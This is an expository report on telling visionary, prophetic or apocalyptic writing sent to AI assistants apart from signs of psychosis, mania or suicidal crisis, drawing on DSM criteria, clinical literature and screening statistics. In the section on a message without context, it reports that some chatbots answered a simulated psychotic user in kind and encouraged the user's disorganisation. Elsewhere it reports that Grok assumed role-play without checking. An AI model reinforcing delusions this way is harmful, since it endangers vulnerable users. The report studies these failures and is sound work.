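# Telling mystical creative writing from signs of crisis in messages to AI assistants

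## What is being told apart, and why is it hard?

People use AI assistants to draft poems, compose prayers, invent scripture and write about the end of the world. Most people who send such text are well, but a few are psychotic, manic or suicidal, and some of these write in much the same style as the others. The assistant must decide, often from only a few lines, whether to respond to the text itself or ask if the person is all right.

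The question became pressing once people began to come out of long chatbot conversations with delusions. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) lists revelatory and messianic experiences among the usual themes of these cases, along with romantic attachment to the AI and the conviction that it is sentient. The paper also describes online "spiral" communities, estimated to have thousands of members, who talk with chatbots about consciousness and awakening and treat the output as revelation. Some of these people are presumably exploring and others are losing touch with reality, and the paper calls the boundary between the two porous.

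### The clinical terms

A person with psychosis loses contact with shared reality and has delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thought and speech. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, lists possible causes including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, dementia, some prescription drugs, misuse of alcohol or drugs, and lack of sleep. Between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year. Changes in behaviour often come first. The person may withdraw, sleep badly, grow suspicious or have unusually intense ideas. A family might notice these changes over a month, but few of them would show in a single message.

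A delusion is a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence and that the person's culture or religion does not explain. This definition draws on the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. Its glossary defines a delusion as a false belief that someone keeps despite obvious proof against it, and exempts beliefs that other members of the person's culture ordinarily accept, such as an article of religious faith. Elsewhere, the 2013 edition drops the word "false" and refers only to fixed beliefs. That change is sensible because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), a person can have the delusion that a spouse is unfaithful and be right; the belief counts as a delusion because no evidence would have changed it.

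If the truth of a belief does not settle whether it is a delusion, a reader of mystical text has to know how the writer holds the belief, and a page of verse seldom shows that. In a passage reproduced by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the manual describes telling a delusion from a strongly held idea as "sometimes difficult". Some delusions are also unfalsifiable in practice, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could count against "the fire speaks through me". Critics of the exemption for shared beliefs see no clear reason why sharing a belief should make it healthy, and they point out that the exemption excludes group delusions by definition. Clinicians therefore also consider factors such as distress and how well the person is functioning.

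A hallucination is a perception without a stimulus. Johns Hopkins Guides' *Hallucinations* distinguishes true hallucinations, in which the person is convinced that the experience is real, from pseudohallucinations, in which someone hears a voice within their own thoughts rather than through the ears, and from vivid imagery. A sentence about singing water could come from any of these, or from a poet who has heard nothing. Even a true hallucination is not specific to any one illness.

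Mania is a period of abnormally raised mood and energy, often with little sleep, racing thoughts and grandiose ideas. According to NIMH's *Bipolar Disorder*, mania in the most severe form of bipolar disorder lasts at least seven days or requires hospital care. People in a manic episode may talk fast about many things at once and feel unusually important, talented or powerful. Any psychotic symptoms tend to match the mood, so the person may falsely believe they are famous or have special powers. Both a manic writer and a healthy poet working on a book can therefore be prolific, joyful and sure of a mission.

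A suicidal crisis is a time when someone is in immediate danger of trying to end their life. It need not involve psychosis. The warning signs in NIMH's *Frequently Asked Questions About Suicide* include talking about wanting to die or being a burden, saying goodbye, giving away important possessions, making a suicide plan, and changing suddenly from great sadness to calm. The list also includes talking or thinking about death often, a sign that would apply to much religious poetry. Even when someone has suicidal thoughts, it is difficult to tell whether they will act on them.

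### Mystical writing and its frame

In this report, "mystical writing" means text in an ecstatic, prophetic, visionary or apocalyptic voice, whether poem, prayer, scripture-like prose or fiction. The definition is based only on voice, so it applies whether or not the writer has had any extraordinary experience. This avoids having to define "mystical experience", a term whose meanings vary so much that any definition must be partly stipulative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mysticism.

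Apocalyptic writing is the part of this subject that scholars have defined most exactly. In the 1979 definition that Felix Just reproduces, an apocalypse is a story in which an otherworldly being gives a human a revelation about both salvation at the end of time and another, supernatural world. Later scholars wanted to add that an apocalypse is meant to interpret present events and to influence, on divine authority, how its audience thinks and behaves. Parts of Daniel, 1 Enoch and 4 Ezra belong to the genre, according to Bible Odyssey, a website on biblical scholarship.

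An apocalypse, as a literary genre, requires a human recipient of secret knowledge and a disclosure about the end. These elements overlap with the themes that the DSM gives for delusions, which include the religious, the grandiose, the persecutory and the referential (the belief that ordinary events carry a personal message). A competent apocalypse therefore contains a good deal that would worry a psychiatrist if a patient said it in the consulting room, so subject matter cannot distinguish mystical writing from signs of crisis.

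A text's frame helps to distinguish mystical creative writing from signs of crisis. The frame is what the writer says or shows the text to be, such as a poem, a prayer, a story or a report of fact. Writers may state it ("here is my draft") or show it with a title, line breaks or a request for help with the metre. The frame determines what the sentences commit the writer to. For example, a novelist can write about a prophet who announces a flood without claiming that a flood is coming.

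A fictional frame deserves some weight because people usually report delusions sincerely and with conviction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and someone who believes that a flood is coming has no obvious motive to call it fiction. But conviction fluctuates, and people hide things. Nicholls and colleagues wrote one test message for a fictional user who plans to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist because the psychiatrist would take them for a symptom. A user like that might just as easily present them as a short story. The absence of a fictional frame doesn't establish delusion either, since a believer may sincerely report words received in prayer as fact and be perfectly well.

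Readers can also assume that a message is fiction or role-play when the writer never said so. In the same tests, xAI's model Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes wrote in its visible reasoning that the user appeared to be role-playing, then played along without checking.

### The possible cases

In the simplest case, the writer is an artist or believer who is mentally well. The text is strange because the writer's tradition is strange, or because of how well or badly the poem is written.

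A person can also be unwell without their writing being a symptom. Someone with bipolar disorder may write psalms for twenty years, most of them between episodes, when mood usually returns to a healthy baseline. Someone who hears voices this week may still write a sonnet as an exercise. Either person may need care, but the poem isn't evidence of that, and a reader who guessed the diagnosis from it would be right only by luck. People tend to overlook this case when they assume that an ill person's writing must come from the illness.

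Writing can also be a symptom of illness. A person may write down what a voice they hear dictates and treat it as information, or their thinking may be so disorganised that their sentences become incoherent. In these cases, a reader can learn something about the illness from the text.

Finally, writing may contain a plan to harm oneself or someone else. This can overlap with psychosis, but a suicidal person in full contact with reality can also write in images. Another of the test messages by Nicholls and colleagues shows how metaphor can hide a plan. The fictional user, who began the conversation depressed, compares his body to a chrysalis that has to dissolve, speaks of graduation, and asks what is waiting on the other side. He never names death or suicide. He insists that he writes from clarity and not despair, but this is not reassuring, because sudden calm is on NIMH's list of warning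 signs.

These cases raise two separate questions, whether the person is ill and whether anyone is in danger. An assistant often cannot tell whether the person is ill. The question about danger is the urgent one, and it is sometimes easier to answer.

### Two ways to be wrong

A crisis signal is anything in a conversation that raises the probability of psychosis, mania, suicide or harm to others enough to change the reply, even if the change is as small as one added question.

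An assistant can raise a false alarm by treating a well person's text as a sign of crisis, or miss a real sign of crisis by treating it as ordinary writing. An assistant that raises the alarm more readily will miss fewer crises but raise more false alarms.

Three measures from medical testing describe how a given test makes this trade. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Suppose, with numbers invented for the arithmetic, that 1,000 people send mystical writing and 10 of them are in crisis. A test flags 9 of the 10, so its sensitivity is 90%. It leaves 891 of the other 990 alone, so its specificity is also 90%. It has still flagged 99 well people along with the 9, and

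$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{9}{9 + 99} \approx 8\%.$$

The test is right for about nine people in ten, but about eleven of every twelve alarms are false, only because well people far outnumber unwell people. Calculating the share of alarms that are false therefore requires knowing what proportion of people are unwell, as well as the test's sensitivity and specificity.

### One text in four settings

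Take four invented sentences:

> I am the reed the fire speaks through. Seven lamps go out on the ninth night. Sister, open the door. The water is singing our names.

They might reach an assistant in any of these ways:

- (A) They are part of a draft for a chapbook, a small booklet of poems, and the sender asks whether line three works.
- (B) A churchgoer explains that the words came during prayer and asks which passages of scripture they echo.
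- (C) The sender adds: "I haven't slept since Tuesday. This isn't a poem. The ninth night is Friday and she has to be in the water with me."
- (D) They arrive alone, with no comment.

The four sentences are identical each time, so any difference in how an assistant ought to reply has to come from their context.

In version A, the sender treats the lines as a piece of writing that could be better or worse. In version B, the churchgoer thinks the words were received rather than invented. Many congregations would find receiving messages in prayer ordinary, even though it looks alarming on a crude checklist, and the sender is asking how the words fit a text that other people share. Version B leaves slightly more room for doubt than version A.

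Version C changes the meaning of almost every phrase. The sender mentions days without sleep, which can be a sign of mania and a cause of psychosis, and says outright that this isn't a poem. The ninth night now has a date, "sister" may be a real woman behind a real door, and the water is now a place where two people could drown. None of this establishes a diagnosis, and the sender has said nothing about dying. The message could even be dialogue from a thriller. But it includes a day, a means and a second person, so an assistant shouldn't wait to find out whether the sender is psychotic, manic or neither before treating it as a possible emergency.

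Version D is the hard one. In December 2025, Nicholls and colleagues tested something close to it by sending five models a message they had written to imitate the disorganised speech of psychosis, with no conversation before it. The message's writer says that the colour of Thursday is leaking into their left side and that there are teeth in the pattern, and asks for help to "hold the categories" or to let them slip. Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered in the same style and encouraged the slipping. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant treated the message as meaningful and offered to help with either. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 replied that the message did not read as poetry, philosophy or a game, and that the writer might be frightened.

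Claude's answer was right, given what the researchers had set out to write. The same answer may not be right for every such message, since a surrealist who was well could have written the Thursday paragraph. The researchers designed every message in the study to be clinically worrying, so the experiment could detect missed signs of illness but not false alarms. A model that treated all strange prose as a sign of illness would have done well. The study also collected only one reply per model to each message in each setting.

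The same message was sent again after a long conversation in which the user had already come to believe that reality was a simulation. With enough of that history, GPT-5.2 also took the incoherence as a sign of risk. Version D has no such history, and its four sentences are coherent, with sound grammar and images that belong together.

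## How do clinicians tell religious experience from psychosis?

Psychiatrists faced a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. When a patient reports that God has spoken or that the world is about to end, the psychiatrist has to work out whether this is faith, illness or some of each. Psychiatrists can watch the patient's face, call a relative and book another appointment, which an AI assistant normally can't do. Even so, they have no well-tested method for making the distinction, and most of the criteria they use concern the patient's life more than what the patient says about God.

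### Why religious content does not settle the matter

Religious themes are common in psychosis, but reported rates vary widely by study and place. Cook (2015), in *Religious psychopathology*, reviewed 55 publications on religious delusions and hallucinations. The share of deluded patients whose delusions had religious content ranged from 1.1% to 80%, with most figures between 20% and 60%. The highest figure represents eight of ten people in an English study, and the lowest represents two of 176 Chinese patients. The study with the lowest figure also found religious or supernatural delusions in a quarter of the deluded patients in Korea, but in none of 225 ethnic Koreans living in China.

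Some of that spread comes from loose definitions. Eight of the studies gave no definition, and researchers disagreed about whether magic, witchcraft and spirit possession counted. Culture evidently matters too. In a comparison of patients with schizophrenia, 53% of the voices that addressed the hearer as "you" had religious themes in Saudi Arabia, against 11% in the United Kingdom. People who become psychotic seem to build delusions from the beliefs around them, so apocalyptic language in a message may reflect what the writer has read and heard more than the writer's health.

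These percentages give the proportion of ill people who have religious ideas, but an assistant would need the proportion of people with religious ideas who are ill.

Cook explains that psychiatrists have traditionally diagnosed by the form of a belief more than by its content. A belief is not a delusion just because its content is religious or political.

Knowing that someone is religious gives a little information about psychosis. *The Role of Spirituality and Religiosity in the Maintenance and Recovery* (Westhead and Georgiades, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that more religious patients tended to have more severe delusions and hallucinations. In one of the studies, a survey of 38,694 people in France, the odds of a psychotic disorder were 1.38 times as high among believers as among non-believers. That would raise a 2% chance of illness to about 2.7%, which is little reason to treat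 a religious poem differently from a secular one. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the faith or the illness came first.

How patients relate to their faith may matter more than how religious they are. In the same review, patients who drew comfort from their faith had better wellbeing and took their medication more reliably. Negative religious coping, such as seeing illness as a punishment from God, was associated with more suicidality and worse social functioning.

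### How the DSM treats religious belief

The DSM's glossary exempts articles of faith from its definition of a delusion, and the manual includes similar cautions under particular disorders. SCRC's *DSM-IV Religious and Spiritual Problems*, an online course for clinicians, quotes the 1994 edition's advice on schizophrenia: in some cultures, seeing the Virgin Mary or hearing God's voice may be a normal part of religious experience. Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Progress or Pathology?*, quote two similar notes from the 2013 edition. The first is that voices heard in a religious ceremony generally don't persist and don't seem abnormal to most of the community. The second is that meditators may deliberately induce a feeling of detachment from their bodies or surroundings without having a disorder, although some later lose control of the state and come to fear it. Lindahl and colleagues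 draw three warning signs from these notes: long duration, loss of control and distress.

This approach protects ordinary members of established religions fairly well. It protects recent converts and lone visionaries less well, because nobody nearby shares their beliefs. It may protect members of the online "spiral" communities too much, since a few thousand strangers who agree with one another might qualify as a culture.

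Applying the exemption also takes knowledge of the religion. The psychiatrists Greenberg and Witztum worked with an ultra-orthodox Jewish sect in Israel, and SCRC lists the signs they used to tell psychosis from strict observance. A psychotic experience tends to be very personal, such as a special message from a religious figure, and its details go beyond what the community believes. The person may be terrified where others would be excited, thinks of little else, and starts to neglect hygiene and social contact. These are only guidelines, since a genuine religious experience can also frighten someone and preoccupy them for a while. A language model may be able to draw on more doctrine than most psychiatrists, but this helps only if the writer's religious community is clear.

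Since 1994 the DSM has also had a category called "religious or spiritual problem", for problems that aren't mental disorders but are distressing enough to bring someone to a clinician. Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025) report in *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* that the current edition expands the category to include moral problems. The category is useful because it recognizes that someone can be distressed without being mentally ill, such as a believer badly shaken by a vision. But it offers little help in telling religious experience from psychosis. Lindahl and colleagues point out that its description is mostly about losing or questioning one's faith, and less about unusual experiences.

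St. Arnaud and Cormier (2017), in *Psychosis or Spiritual Emergency*, think clinicians could do better by looking at a person's history from childhood on. They argue that psychotic disorders usually develop slowly, so clinicians should not immediately treat a sudden episode in someone with no earlier difficulties as a psychotic disorder. But they also report that nearly half of schizophrenic psychoses in adults follow marked abnormalities in childhood. More than half therefore do not, so a clinician who relied on an untroubled childhood to rule out psychosis would wrongly reassure many people who were ill.

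### Nine criteria

Clinicians look at a person's history and circumstances because religious and psychotic experiences can be so alike. In 1997 Jackson and Fulford used three detailed case histories to argue that neither the form nor the content of an experience shows whether it is spiritual or pathological. They looked instead at the person's ability to act afterwards, which they said fails in illness and grows stronger in spiritual experience. Other scholars have disputed this rule, and a practical drawback is that it requires waiting to see what the person does.

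Two researchers in Brazil later combed 135 articles for features that might mark a healthy spiritual experience, and arrived at nine. They run here from the one with most agreement among writers to the one with least:

1. The person does not suffer from the experience. This holds better in the long run than at the start, when a spiritual experience can be painful too.
2. The person still functions, which means working, keeping up relationships and managing daily life.
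3. The experience is short and happens only now and then. Some trained mediums are an exception and sustain such states for longer without apparent harm.
4. The person keeps a critical attitude and can doubt whether the experience was objectively real.
5. The experience fits the person's culture or religion.
6. The person has no other psychiatric disorder.
7. The person has some control over the experience, such as being able to keep it to suitable times and places.
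8. The experience leads to personal growth over time.
9. The experience turns the person towards others and away from self-absorption.

Agreement among writers is weaker evidence than it sounds, because writers can repeat one another, and the two researchers warned that hardly any controlled studies had tested the list. They meant clinicians to weigh the nine criteria together. But Lindahl and colleagues observe that nobody has established which criteria are necessary or sufficient, so it is unclear how clinicians should weigh them.

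The criteria can mislead when applied to individual cases. The churchgoer in version B, whose words came during prayer, does well on culture but might do badly on critical attitude, since many devout people do not doubt that God speaks to them. Someone recently bereaved would fail the first criterion whatever their visions were like. A person in the early days of mania may feel wonderful, believe they are growing and want to save everyone they meet, and so appear to satisfy the first, eighth and ninth criteria.

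Distress may also depend on how other people respond to the experience. *Trauma and Social Pathways to Psychosis, and Where the Two Paths Meet* recounts Jackson and Fulford's case of "Sara", who described her experiences as terrifying until a priest validated them. If responses like the priest's change the outcome, the first criterion partly measures how the people around someone react. This is only one case, and the same validation might harm someone whose fear was a response to real illness.

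### Lukoff's criteria for mystical experience with psychotic features

In 1985 the American psychologist David Lukoff proposed criteria, which SCRC reproduces, for a narrower and more difficult group, people who have hallucinations and delusions during a mystical experience and are likely to do well afterward. The episode must resemble a mystical experience, the signs must point to a good outcome, and there must be no significant risk of suicide or homicide.

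Lukoff recognised a mystical experience by five features. The mood is ecstatic. The person feels they have gained new knowledge, like the seventeenth-century shoemaker Jacob Boehme, who reported learning more in a quarter of an hour than in years at a university. Perception changes, from heightened senses to visions and voices. Any delusions have themes from mythology. Thought stays organised, without the incoherence or sudden blocks that occur in some psychotic disorders.

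Lukoff lists eight mythological themes that he took as signs in the person's favour: death, rebirth, a journey or mission, encounters with spirits, cosmic conflict, magical powers, a new society and union with the divine. A crude safety filter would probably flag all eight. Lukoff drew on the psychiatrist John Perry's research and other accounts of patients who had recovered. He contrasts these themes with delusions about such things as a transmitter in the brain, poisoned food or an impostor wife.

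Under this scheme, a good outcome is more likely if the person functioned well beforehand, fell ill over a period of three months or less, had been under identifiable stress, and is curious about the experience. The danger condition is deliberately narrow, so clinicians should use it to exclude someone only when the danger seems imminent, not for bizarre behaviour that threatens nobody.

SCRC presents these criteria as hypotheses that still need testing, to see whether clinicians would agree when using them and whether they identify the right people. Mania may be hard to rule out because it can also begin quickly and bring joy, sudden insight and a sense of mission. Organised thought is only a limited guide, because some manic people express themselves fluently. Mythological themes are also weaker evidence when the only evidence is text. A patient who tells a doctor about marrying Christ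 is reporting a belief, but a poet who writes the same thing may only be following a tradition, so the theme would not help predict how the poet will fare.

### What separates patients from well people

Later research supports Lukoff's concern with disorganised thought but gives little support to judging people by their visions. Feise-Mahnkopp (2020), in *Transliminality*, compared mystical experience with the opening phase of psychosis and found differences in what came before and after the experiences, but none in what the experiences are like.

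Researchers can also compare patients with people who hear voices or have other psychotic experiences but need no care. *The victimisation experience schedule* reports on 82 patients, 92 of these well people and 83 controls. The patients and the well people did not differ in their current or lifetime scores on an interview about unusual experiences. The patients did score higher on standard scales of positive symptoms (which include hallucinations, delusions and disordered speech) and negative symptoms (losses of normal capacities such as motivation, pleasure and emotional expression). These results suggest that merely having unusual experiences is a poor guide to whether someone needs care. They don't prove that perceptions never differ between the groups, because the positive scale also covers hallucinations.

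Other comparisons have also repeatedly found that unusual perceptions and beliefs in things like telepathy don't distinguish patients from well people, while disorganised thinking and behaviour, negative symptoms and impaired functioning distinguish them better. Paranoid suspicion is also much rarer among well people. The result for functioning is partly due to how researchers form the two groups. They sort people by whether they need care, and people who can't cope with daily life are more likely to need it.

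The study also complicates the third of the nine criteria, short duration. The well people's experiences had begun at a younger age than the patients' and had gone on for more years. If short duration is a healthy sign, it must refer to the length of each episode. A writer's mention of having heard an angel since childhood is no particular cause for alarm.

### The criteria in Buddhist communities

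Lindahl and colleagues raise a more basic objection to much of this literature. They examined three articles that compared psychosis with mysticism and found that the evidence for the two was of different kinds. One article based its account of psychosis on current research on patients, but its account of mysticism almost entirely on older theoretical texts, above all W. T. Stace's *Mysticism and Philosophy*, which counts only positive experiences as mystical. Under that definition, mystics are bound to come out happier than patients, and nobody had asked living practitioners comparable questions.

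So the researchers turned to interviews with 60 Western Buddhists who had had difficulties while meditating, mostly on intensive retreats, and 32 experts, mostly meditation teachers, from the Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions. They coded the interviews against the nine criteria, which they merged into eight, and added three that emerged from the interviews: the qualities of the experience itself, the circumstances in which it began, and whether the teacher had the skill and resources to deal with it.

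Even within one religion, people interpret the same experience differently. A Theravāda teacher called visions a big red flag. A Zen teacher told a student that her hallucination was encouraging and also nothing, and that she should let it go. Tibetan practitioners had a word, *nyams*, for passing experiences that could include hearing voices or feeling eaten by demons, and regarded them as natural. An assistant that knew only that a writer was Buddhist could not have known which of these reactions to expect.

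Distress was an ambiguous sign, because some Theravāda Buddhists expect a stage of terror on the way to insight. One teacher distinguished between people who feel terror but stay seated and people who have to run out of the room. Another became concerned when someone felt overwhelmed for days on end. Teachers also disagreed about duration. One thought each difficult stage should last no more than a day, while another thought the stages together could take months or years.

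Many teachers worried when practitioners lost control, but how they responded depended on the community. One Zen practitioner roared at a nun who had prompted him to stand up, then fell into hysterical laughter. A monk told him to leave until he was in control of himself. The practitioner later decided that it had been a manic episode. Elsewhere, a practitioner yelled in a trance, and two people took her aside and sat with her until she was calmer.

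People mentioned critical attitude almost only when judging hallucinations, delusions, disorganised thinking or disruptive behaviour, but in those cases it often decided their judgement. A woman who could not tell whether she was in her body or in her reflection feared that she had gone crazy. Her husband reassured her by pointing out that she still knew it was an altered state. Another practitioner said he began to get worse when he could no longer recognise his mental images as images.

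Positive effects and psychiatric history were poor criteria. Positive effects can confirm that an experience was spiritual only after the decision about whether to help has been made. Psychiatric history was unreliable and unfair. Some teachers blamed nearly every difficulty on an earlier disorder, yet only 32% of the practitioners reported a psychiatric history. Counting every strange experience in a person with such a history as illness rules out the possibility that any of them is religious. An assistant that knows a user's diagnosis could make the same mistake with the user's poems.

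There was more agreement about when to intervene. Everyone treated suicidality as a problem, and teachers regularly intervened over lost sleep, mania, delusions, disruptive behaviour and declining ability to function, often without first deciding whether the experience was religious. Lindahl and colleagues conclude that asking whether someone needs help is frequently more useful than asking what the experience really was. One woman whose emotional life was impaired for a year described the experience as both a bipolar episode and a spiritual awakening, and she would have needed support either way.

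The interviews record how experienced people tell the spiritual from the pathological when they know the tradition and often the person. They can't show how accurate any criterion is, because the researchers chose people who had difficulties to report, asked about those difficulties afterwards, and had no standard question about how interviewees made the distinction. One teacher who was also a clinician stressed the value of knowing someone for a long time, and said of a single emergency-room evaluation, "I don't know that I could differentiate." An assistant that receives one message has less information than a doctor doing that evaluation.

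### Follow-up studies

To test the nine criteria properly, researchers would have to rate people on them soon after an unusual experience and check years later who had become ill. No published study appears to have done this. Two follow-up studies come closest.

In Brazil, researchers followed 115 people whose disturbing experiences had led them to seek help at Spiritist centres, where mediums claim to communicate with the dead. The number of unusual experiences they had at the start did not predict their quality of life a year later. Disorganised thinking predicted a worse quality of life, and a capacity to direct one's own life predicted a better one. These findings agree with the comparisons of patients and well people, with the advantage that the measurements came before the outcome.

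van der Zeijst, Veling and colleagues (2022), in *Course of psychotic experiences and disorders among apprentice traditional health practitioners*, studied people in rural South Africa who believed that their ancestors had called them to become healers. The call often comes as voices and powerful dreams. During an apprenticeship that can last years, a trainer teaches the apprentice to interpret the voices and manage them. Of the original 48 apprentices, 42 took part in the follow-up three years later. Seven of the 42 had had a psychotic disorder at the start, and six of those seven now had no psychiatric diagnosis. Psychotic experiences caused less distress than before, and 41 of the 42 said that the training had improved their symptoms.

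The training supplies cultural fit and control, but the study can't show that these caused the improvement, because it had no comparison group of people who heard the call and did not train. St. Arnaud and Cormier cite an estimate that 75% to 90% of psychotic experiences are transitory, so some of the apprentices would presumably have improved anyway. Four had a psychotic disorder at follow-up, and at least three of them had not had one at the start. Psychiatrists who knew Zulu culture also diagnosed those seven disorders among people whose communities fully accepted the call, so cultural fit does not rule out illness.

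### What a chat can show

Clinicians can apply most of these criteria because they can examine and question the patient and get missing information from other people. A chat provides much less information. Version D, the four visionary lines with no comment, shows that the writer can produce coherent sentences but provides almost no evidence on the other criteria. Version C provides more, including passing mentions of lost sleep and a plan with a date.

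Asking the user helps with many of the criteria, but the answers come from the person whose judgement is in doubt. Someone who is manic may sincerely report feeling better than ever, and someone who fears a diagnosis may claim doubts that they don't have. A long conversation can reveal changes that the user hasn't noticed, such as messages at all hours or a poem that has gradually become a set of instructions. But if the assistant has spent weeks agreeing that the user is a prophet, the conversation has also given the belief support, which should not be treated as the support of a culture.

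The table shows how these limits affect each criterion. It adds three signs from Lukoff and the later research to the original nine. The entries are judgements about what text can show, and nobody has tested them.

| Criterion | Visible in one message | Visible over a long conversation | Obtainable by asking | Not obtainable in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Sometimes, if the writer mentions it | Often | Yes | Restlessness, breathing, facial expression |
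| Functioning | Rarely | Partly, through missed work or lost sleep | Yes, in the person's own account | What family and colleagues see |
| Duration | Only if the writer gives dates | Partly, for the period of the chat | Yes, roughly | A reliable record of when it began |
| Critical attitude | Sometimes, through the frame | Often, in how the person takes disagreement | Yes | Whether professed doubt is sincere |
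| Cultural fit | Sometimes, if the writer names a tradition | Partly | Yes | Whether the community would agree |
| Other disorders | Rarely | Partly | Only if the person knows and is willing to say | Medical records and an examination |
| Control | Rarely | Partly, in whether the person can change the subject | Yes | How the person behaves elsewhere |
| Personal growth | No | Only over months | Partly | The eventual outcome |
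| Concern for others | Weakly | Partly | Partly | How the person actually treats people |
| Disorganised thought | Sometimes, in the wording | Often | Indirectly, in how clear the answers are | Disorganised behaviour away from the keyboard |
| Negative symptoms | No | Weakly | Partly, for lost motivation or pleasure | Flat voice and expression |
| Danger to self or others | Sometimes, if the writer states a plan | Sometimes | Yes, if the person answers honestly | Concealed intent, and what is within reach |

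## What do screening questionnaires find in believers and artists?

Nobody has established how accurate the clinical criteria are, but psychiatrists have accuracy figures for screening questionnaires, which are short sets of questions people answer about themselves. Researchers have also given such questionnaires to Druids, visitors to an esoteric fair, poets and painters, so we can see which answers these groups share with patients.

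### How screening works

Screening for psychosis usually has two stages. People fill in a questionnaire, and a clinician then interviews those who score above a cut-off, mostly to find people at "clinical high risk", whose symptoms typically resemble psychosis but are too mild to count as it. The questionnaire can produce many false alarms and still be useful, because the interview corrects them. An assistant that acted on a score alone would skip that correction.

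The most widely used questionnaire is the Prodromal Questionnaire, named after the prodrome, the early phase before an illness fully develops. Researchers later cut the original 92 items to a 21-item brief version (PQ-B) and a 16-item version (PQ-16). The PQ-16 has nine items on odd perceptions, such as hearing whispers that others can't hear, and five on unusual or suspicious ideas, such as "I often feel that others have it in for me". The other two concern loss of interest and anxiety about meeting people. Respondents mark each item true or false and rate how much distress the true ones cause.

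The PQ-16 has done best among people who were already seeking help. *The validity of the 16-item version of the Prodromal Questionnaire (PQ-16)* (2012) drew on 3,533 young adults who had sought help from mental health services in The Hague for problems other than psychosis. With a cut-off of six true answers, sensitivity and specificity were both 87%. *Neurophysiology for Detection of High Risk for Psychosis* gives the positive predictive value as 44%, which means that more than half of the positive results were false alarms even in this help-seeking group.

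The interview is better at identifying people in danger of psychosis. Raballo, Preti and Poletti (2026), in *Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers*, pooled 14 studies of 4,477 people seeking help. They estimated that 14.7% of those whom interviewers had rated at high risk became psychotic during follow-up, which averaged three years, against 1.6% of the rest. Most of the high-risk group therefore did not become psychotic in that time, though the real share who did may be somewhat higher, because the analysis counted everyone who dropped out as free of psychosis.

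Early detection also misses most of the people it is meant for. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Sensitivity of the clinical high-risk and familial high-risk approaches for psychotic disorders*, pooled four widely differing estimates and put the sensitivity of the high-risk approach at 6.7%. Presumably many of the people it missed never came to a service that screened for risk.

### Why accuracy falls outside the clinic

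Gauld, Fourneret and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the elephant in the screening room*, gave the PQ-16 online to 936 people aged 18 to 35 in France and the United Kingdom, most of them students. Of these, 418 reached the clinical cut-off of six. Nobody interviewed them, so the number at risk is unknown, but it is very unlikely to have been close to half the sample.

A healthy person could easily reach six. A tired student might have lost interest in old hobbies, often get déjà vu, dread meeting strangers, have ringing ears, be suddenly distracted by distant sounds and feel that part of their body isn't working as it used to. Each of those answers adds one point, the same as hearing voices. Gauld and colleagues found that the items on lost interest and social anxiety contributed little to measuring severity, while those on hearing voices and seeing things contributed most.

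In *Screening the Community for Individuals at Clinical High Risk (CHR) for Psychosis*, Loch, Ara and colleagues (2025) screened young adults in São Paulo who weren't seeking help, using the PQ-16 and nine further questions about perception and thinking. They then interviewed 174 people with high combined scores. The 75 found to be at high risk of psychosis averaged 10.1 on the PQ-16, and the other 99 averaged 9.1, a difference small enough to be chance. Among people who had already scored high, then, a very high score was not much more worrying.

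The best cut-off in São Paulo was eight, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 54%. The specificity would probably be higher in the general public, because the researchers had selected 99 of the 143 people without high-risk status for their high scores. The true sensitivity is probably lower, because the researchers interviewed only 44 low scorers and so had little chance of finding cases the questionnaire had missed. They also excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis, and their margins of error were wide.

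One remedy is to raise the cut-off. *Psychosis risk screening in different populations using the Prodromal Questionnaire* (Savill, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the research and recommended higher thresholds wherever fewer people are at risk. But a higher threshold can miss more of the people who are at risk. *Cortical Complexity in People at Ultra-High-Risk for Psychosis Moderated by Childhood Trauma* reported that, among Chinese college students, a cut-off of nine gave a specificity of 73% and a sensitivity of only 68%. The PQ-B, with a cut-off of 24 on its distress-weighted score, caught more cases but had a specificity of 61%.

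Even if a questionnaire were as accurate in the community as in the clinic, most of the people it flagged would not be at high risk, because high risk is rare there. Loch and colleagues cite a community rate of 1.7%. At that rate, a test with 87% sensitivity and specificity would be wrong about roughly nine of every ten people it flagged.

### Hare Krishnas, Druids and visitors to an esoteric fair

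The psychologist Emmanuelle Peters and colleagues designed the Peters Delusions Inventory to study delusion-like beliefs in the general population. They took its themes from a standard psychiatric interview and softened the wording. In the current version, respondents answer 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they ever feel as if something on television was written especially for them. For every "yes", they rate on five-point scales how distressing the belief is, how much they think about it and how convinced they are. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* averages each rating over the beliefs a person holds, to separate the strength of the beliefs from their number.

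The inventory is more a research measure than a screening test, and it has no agreed cut-off, whereas the PQ-16 has a cut-off of six. *The neurobiology of schizotypy* quotes Peters's reason for the extra ratings: "It is not what you believe but how you believe it".

Peters, Day and colleagues (1999), in *Delusional ideation in religious and psychotic populations*, gave the questionnaire to members of two new religious movements, Hare Krishnas and Druids, and to Christians, non-religious people and psychotic in-patients who had delusions. The Hare Krishnas and Druids could not be distinguished from the patients by the number of items they agreed with or by their level of conviction, but they were significantly less distressed and less preoccupied, and had less florid symptoms. The Christians scored no differently from the non-religious group on any measure.

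The failure to find a difference in conviction between Druids and patients is awkward, because a delusion is by definition a belief that evidence won't change. It suggests that an assistant that treated certainty as a warning sign would flag many devout people, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally convinced.

The distress result also needs some caution. In-patients are in hospital partly because they, or people around them, could no longer cope, so the difference in distress between them and practising Druids is likely to be larger than any difference among people who write to an assistant.

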